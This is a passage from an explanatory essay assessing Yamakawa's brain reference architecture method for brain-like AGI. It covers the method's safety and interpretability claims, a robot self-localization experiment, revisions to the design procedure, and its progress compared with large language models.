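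In the preprint, Yamakawa notes that researchers still struggle to observe activity across the whole brain in enough detail, whereas developers can record every signal in a program. They would still have to interpret the recordings. Even if a component is labelled as the one that calculates action values, developers would have to work out which actions it has learned to value, and why. The label could also be wrong, since the functions in an HCD are hypotheses and the fidelity checks have no pass mark.

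Other researchers have also looked to neuroscience for safer or more interpretable AI, including Mineault and colleagues in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) and Rao and colleagues in a December 2025 paper. This supports using neuroscience in safety work, but not necessarily Yamakawa's approach, because researchers can borrow methods for studying brains, or a single mechanism, without structuring an entire AGI like a brain.

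### Does speeding up AGI leave less time for safety?

If Yamakawa's method brought AGI sooner, as he promises in the paper's title, safety researchers would have less time to prepare. He told the Future of Life Institute that it was not at all too early to work on safety, and that a good strategy for ensuring complete safety "remains elusive". He also expected the step from human-level AGI to vast superintelligence to be very short, so most of the preparation would have to happen before AGI reached human level.

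Yamakawa had other reasons for wanting AGI built quickly. He thought its greatest benefit would be faster progress in science and technology, which could help with environmental problems and food supply and let people settle in space, which would make a single disaster less likely to kill everyone. But he also blamed technological progress for putting destructive power into more people's hands. He was also motivated by national competition, and told Dentsu-ho, a Japanese business publication, that Japan "must absolutely avoid being left behind" in AI.

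One good reply to the objection is that a published BRA would give safety researchers an architecture to study before anyone had built the system. The interviewers said that Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had argued that it is hard to design safety mechanisms for an AGI when nobody knows what its architecture will be. The BRA's value for this purpose would depend on whether the first AGI resembled it, and by 2024 Yamakawa was no longer counting on that.

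His 2024 essay suggests another reply. If other companies are going to build AGI regardless, Yamakawa's work may not bring the date forward by much, and a human-like go-between would be useful only if it were ready in time. On this view, the timing of brain-like AGI relative to other kinds is what matters. That is a fair reason to hurry only if brain-like AGI is safer, which depends on the arguments about motives and interpretability. Publishing the design could also help developers who want the brain's abilities but don't care about its capacity for empathy.

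## Who has used the method, and has it sped up AGI?

Yamakawa and his collaborators are the main users of the method, and nothing they have built so far shows that it speeds up AGI. AMiner, an academic search engine, lists 10 citations of Yamakawa's paper. AMiner may have missed some, but 10 is few for a 2021 paper that proposes a standard for others to adopt.

Three of the most substantial papers that build on the method are a framework for designing robots, an experiment in robot navigation and a design for imagination. Yamakawa co-authored all three. They all use the method, and the framework paper also repeats the design-space argument as its motivation. New methods normally start with their inventor's group, but these papers can't show whether people outside it could build from a brain reference architecture (BRA), which was the point of the standard format.

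The Japanese government has kept paying for the work. KAKEN, the national database of research grants, lists a project led by Yamakawa, *Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture*, that runs from June 2022 to March 2027.

### One kind of model for every brain region

Yamakawa lets programmers fill their modules with any learning algorithm that works. Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model*, saw a problem with this freedom. Modules that use unrelated algorithms are hard to join together, and a robot needs all its modules to learn at once from what it senses and does. (The lead author is Tadahiro Taniguchi. Akira Taniguchi, who led the earlier work on the hippocampus, is a co-author.)

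They proposed writing every module as a probabilistic generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce observed data. If the hidden cause is a cup on a table, the data might be a camera image of it. The model can predict the image from the cup, and it can also work backwards from the image to the cup, which is called inference.

The brain's wiring doesn't fit this scheme neatly. In an ordinary model of this kind, inference runs backwards along the links that carry predictions, but an axon carries signals in only one direction, and many connections in the brain have no matching return path. The brain also has many loops, which these models don't allow. Taniguchi and colleagues therefore give inference its own set of links, and they treat one link in each loop as a step forward in time.

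A designer then labels every link in the hypothetical component diagram (HCD) as either prediction or inference. Anatomy helps in the neocortex, where pathways leading inward from the senses can count as inference and pathways leading back out as prediction. It gives no such guide inside the hippocampus, so the researchers used robot mapping instead, as in the earlier hippocampus model.

They also describe several working robots. One learned concepts of objects, and the words for them, by interacting with people. Another learned to use objects through its own experience. These robots aren't evidence for Yamakawa's method, because the main prototype followed a 1999 proposal by the neuroscientist Kenji Doya "instead of using the BRA". Doya suggested that the cerebellum learns from correct answers, the basal ganglia learn from rewards, and the cerebral cortex finds patterns without either. Most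 of the robots also date from before 2020, so they could hardly have used a method published in 2021. Doya's three-part scheme was enough to get them working, and it isn't clear how much the far greater detail of the BRA would have added.

### The kidnapped robot experiment

Nakashima, Otake and colleagues (2024) reported the most informative test of software designed with the method in *Hippocampal formation-inspired global self-localization*. They worked on the kidnapped robot problem, in which someone picks up a robot that is navigating a building and puts it down somewhere else, and the robot's software has to correct its estimate of where it is. Rats may do something similar. When a rat's surroundings suddenly change, cells in CA3, a part of the hippocampus, switch abruptly from one pattern of activity to another.

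Monte Carlo localization is a standard way to track a robot's position. The program keeps a large set of guesses about the robot's position and direction, shifts them as the robot moves, and favours those that best fit the laser scanner's readings to a map. After a kidnapping, most of the guesses are in the wrong place. An improved version, expansion resetting, spreads the guesses outward when the readings stop fitting the map. But it assumes the robot is still nearby, so it can settle on a wrong spot that looks like the right one.

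Nakashima and colleagues combined Monte Carlo localization with a neural network that learns from camera images how a scene changes over time. They matched the localization program to the medial entorhinal cortex, and the network to the hippocampus and the neighbouring lateral entorhinal cortex. They built two versions:

- The merged version represents three parts of the hippocampus (the dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1) with a single variable.
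- The split version has one variable for the dentate gyrus and CA3 and another for CA1.

In both versions, 75% of the guesses about position came from the localization program and 25% from the network.

Nakashima and colleagues ran their tests in simulations of two homes, one about 11 by 19 metres and the other about 10 by 12. To collect training data, a person steered the simulated robot for six hours in the larger home and three in the smaller one. The training data included no kidnappings. The team then ran both of their versions and both standard programs on 18 routes, 20 times each. Every run began with 2,000 guesses scattered across the whole map. Four of the routes included a kidnapping, and the table gives the average error on those four, which combines the error in position, in metres, with the error in direction.

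| Kidnapping route | Monte Carlo localization | With expansion resetting | Merged version | Split version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger home, route 10 | 2.46 | 2.12 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Larger home, route 11 | 3.79 | 3.76 | 3.11 | 1.14 |
| Smaller home, route 6 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 1.57 | 0.40 |
| Smaller home, route 7 | 1.57 | 1.31 | 1.57 | 0.31 |

A run counted as a recovery if the estimate came within half a metre and about six degrees of the truth at least once. The split version recovered in every run on three of the routes and in 45% of runs on route 10, where no other program recovered. On route 7 the other programs sometimes recovered, but they took about 100 steps, compared with about 18 for the split version.

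The split version had the lowest error on five of the 14 ordinary routes, the merged version on five and expansion resetting on four. The five routes where the merged version did best all started in the centre of the home, and Nakashima and colleagues suspect that it did well there because its initial state happened to correspond to the centre.

The split version has a large advantage after a kidnapping, but its brain-based design may explain little of it. The standard programs estimated the robot's position from its movements, the laser scanner and the map. Both brain-based versions also had a camera and hours of training in the same home, so they would probably have had an advantage with any arrangement of parts.

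Comparing the merged version with the split one is fairer, since both had the camera, but they differ in more than anatomy. The merged version uses its previous estimate of the robot's position to help determine the next, so mistakes tend to persist. The split version treats position as an observation, like the camera image, and can infer it from what is currently in view. That alone could explain why it recovers so quickly, and an engineer could have made the same change without knowing about CA1. Nakashima and colleagues discuss this difference, but they conclude that the structure of the hippocampus is a primary factor in its functions. Separating the two explanations would require testing a version that treats position as the split version does but doesn't follow the anatomy.

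As further evidence for the resemblance, Nakashima and colleagues report that some of the 200 units that correspond to CA3 and the dentate gyrus in the split version stayed constant wherever the robot was, so the network needed fewer units to tell places apart. They compare this to the sparse activity that neuroscientists find in CA3. The match is interesting because nobody programmed it in, but the constant units may also have been unnecessary to the network.

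The study shows the method working roughly as Yamakawa intended when several hypotheses remain. Two designs were compatible with the anatomy, and one performed much better at the task in an experiment. This amount of trial and error was manageable for one brain region.

### How the method has changed

Structure-constrained interface decomposition (SCID), the procedure for proposing functions that fit the anatomy, proved hard to apply to large parts of the brain. *Brain-consistent architecture for imagination* (Yamakawa, Fukawa and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. SCID starts with a map of the region detailed down to populations of a single cell type, which is hard to make for a wide area. Even with that map, it is hard to break an abstract ability like imagination into functions small enough for each population.

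Their function-oriented version of SCID starts from the ability instead. Designers first define the ability and list what it requires. Next, they divide it into functions that meet those requirements, while staying consistent with a few major facts about the brain, and design a component for each function. They then look for a brain region whose inputs, outputs and likely processing suit each component. If they can't find one, they divide the ability differently. Once each component has a region, they can apply the original SCID to that smaller area.

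In their design for imagination, Yamakawa and colleagues emphasize what they call modes. A mode marks an imagined scene as, for example, a memory, a prediction, an intention or somebody else's belief. A person who pictures a locked front door needs to know whether they are remembering locking it or planning to. They assign the component that maintains the current mode to a particular area of the neocortex. The neocortex as a whole stores and runs the imagined content, and the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath it, divides it into zones. The thalamus and basal ganglia together manipulate the content, and the hippocampal formation records what happened.

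This proposal for imagination is more specific than the one in the 2021 preprint, but it gives anatomy a smaller role. In the original method, the brain's wiring constrains the design from the beginning, whereas here the designers do most of their work before they match components to brain regions. Matching can still rule out a design at the end if the criteria are strict enough for some designs to fail. If designers can usually find some region that seems suitable, matching will do little to narrow the search.

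The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023, revised April 2024) makes a similar concession. Designers sometimes need a uniform circuit, the smallest unit of the map, that isn't in the database. If they can't find anatomical support for it, the guide allows them to add a temporary entry labelled "makeshift". This lets the project continue, but a program can then match its map perfectly because someone added to the map to suit the program.

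The guide also recommends choosing a reasonably wide brain region, since a narrow one with simple wiring is compatible with too many hypotheses. But SCID works less well on wide regions. The method therefore seems to work best on mid-sized regions, about the size of the hippocampal formation, where researchers have also produced the most convincing examples.

Another addition is the function realization graph, a diagram that shows how small functions combine into larger ones. It makes designers distinguish what a circuit can do from what the system needs it to do. For example, when two groups of neurons inhibit each other, the circuit can switch between two patterns of output whatever it is connected to. The guide calls this a capability. Choosing between two actions is a requirement, which the circuit meets only if its inputs represent those actions. Without this distinction, designers can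 easily conclude that a circuit does a job because it could.

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative has also set up the inspection process that was only proposed in the preprint. Its data portal, BRAES (2023), opened in February 2023. Contributors submit their maps and diagrams, a program checks the format, and experts then review the content against much the same criteria that Yamakawa proposed in 2021. The portal publishes accepted data for anyone to reuse. The organisation later held an international workshop. According to Yamakawa, in *[Call for Participants] 1st International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, researchers there would share such data for use as design specifications for human-like AI.

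The guide tells contributors to keep as many plausible diagrams as they can. Ideally the evidence would single out one, but if only one is left because contributors considered too few alternatives, the guide treats the work as unfinished. Keeping several helps because a diagram that works for one region may be incompatible with those for neighbouring regions, and the team will then need another. But it also leaves more rival hypotheses to combine across the whole brain, and testing them will need much more than the two-way comparison in the robot study.

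### Progress along the roadmap

In the preprint, Yamakawa sets four milestones on the way to AGI. Researchers must map the anatomy of nearly the whole brain, propose functions for nearly all of it, and build integrated software that covers it. They can then search for an AGI among designs of this kind, mainly by running the software in a virtual environment and updating the constraints as neuroscience advances. Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2023) followed this with a separate roadmap, *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development*, which appeared in the journal *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2024.

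The anatomical map is the furthest along. According to the design guide, the organisation has created a dataset for the entire brain, called WholeBIF. But the guide also includes instructions for contributors to add circuits and connections they find missing. In *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain*, Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa (2024) wrote that covering the whole brain would require software that automatically extracts anatomy from the neuroscience literature. Presumably the existing map reaches every major region but lacks detail in many of them, so this milestone is partly complete.

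Work on the extraction software had already started. The University of Tokyo lists a 2023 project that pulled descriptions of brain regions and their connections from papers using "dialogue prompts", which suggests a chatbot-style language model. It also lists a study of how credible the extracted information was, which matters a lot because most of the programmers can't check the map themselves.

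The functional diagrams are patchier. The hippocampal formation has a detailed one, while the design for imagination covers a much wider area in far less detail. Researchers have also used SCID on the small circuits that recur throughout the neocortex, proposing, for instance, that some cells in layer 3 carry predictions and some in layer 4 carry evidence from the senses. This is progress on the second milestone, but a coherent diagram of the whole brain is still a long way off.

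The third milestone looks even further away. The kidnapped-robot software covers only the hippocampus and its surroundings, and an engineer has to supply the map of the building in advance. Taniguchi and colleagues' robots combined modules for several regions, but without the BRA. The University of Tokyo treats even a completed first version of the integrated software as an intermediate goal, after which most of the work would be merging and tuning modules from different projects. The search for an AGI in the fourth milestone depends on that software.

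WBAI aimed to complete a human-like AGI by 2030. In 2024, Ashihara and colleagues were still planning how to automate the first of the four milestones. WBAI now seems very unlikely to meet its target by this route, unless automation makes the later milestones far quicker to reach than the first.

### Has it accelerated anything?

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text and other data. Their developers did not design them from a map of the brain. A single system can hold a conversation, write software and work on mathematical problems, which makes it much closer to general intelligence than anything BRA-driven development has produced.

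Developers got very far with a fairly uniform design and a great deal of training. This counts against the design-space argument, which holds that they are unlikely to find a good general design unless they copy the brain. The resulting systems may still not be AGI, and the abilities they lack may need a brain-like layout, but Yamakawa would need to say which abilities those are and show that a brain-like system has them.

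AI companies have had vastly more money, computers and staff than a small Japanese non-profit, so the comparison doesn't show that brain-based development would have been slower with equal resources. But Yamakawa promises acceleration in his paper's title, and the field has moved quickly without relying on his method.

Yamakawa could defend a narrower claim, that the method speeds up the design of brain-like software. This is plausible, because a team that starts with a reviewed diagram doesn't have to read the neuroscience literature from scratch. But the robot study doesn't test this claim, because Nakashima and colleagues measured how well their programs located a robot and didn't compare how long the programs took to design with and without the BRA.

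There are also reasons to continue with brain-based AI besides building AGI first. Taniguchi and colleagues want robots that learn throughout their lives, as infants do, by moving around and handling things. They argued that AI which depends on people labelling its training examples can't do this, and that human-like intelligence should be demonstrated in a body in the real world. The argument about labels is weaker now, because large language models learn mostly from unlabelled text. Their argument about bodies is stronger, since a household robot has to cope with one particular home and keep learning from what happens there, as the brain can. But the kidnapped-robot study offers only limited support for this, because it took place in simulation with fixed training data.

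Yamakawa has also continued to argue that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to interpret and more compatible with people. Those benefits would be worth having even if another kind of AGI came first, and they now seem a better reason for the work than reaching AGI sooner.

Large language models have overtaken this approach, but they may end up helping it. People are slow at reading thousands of anatomy papers and recording every connection, and language models might do this well. If they can do it accurately, they could remove one of the main obstacles to completing the map. Researchers would still have to work out what the circuits compute, which is harder.
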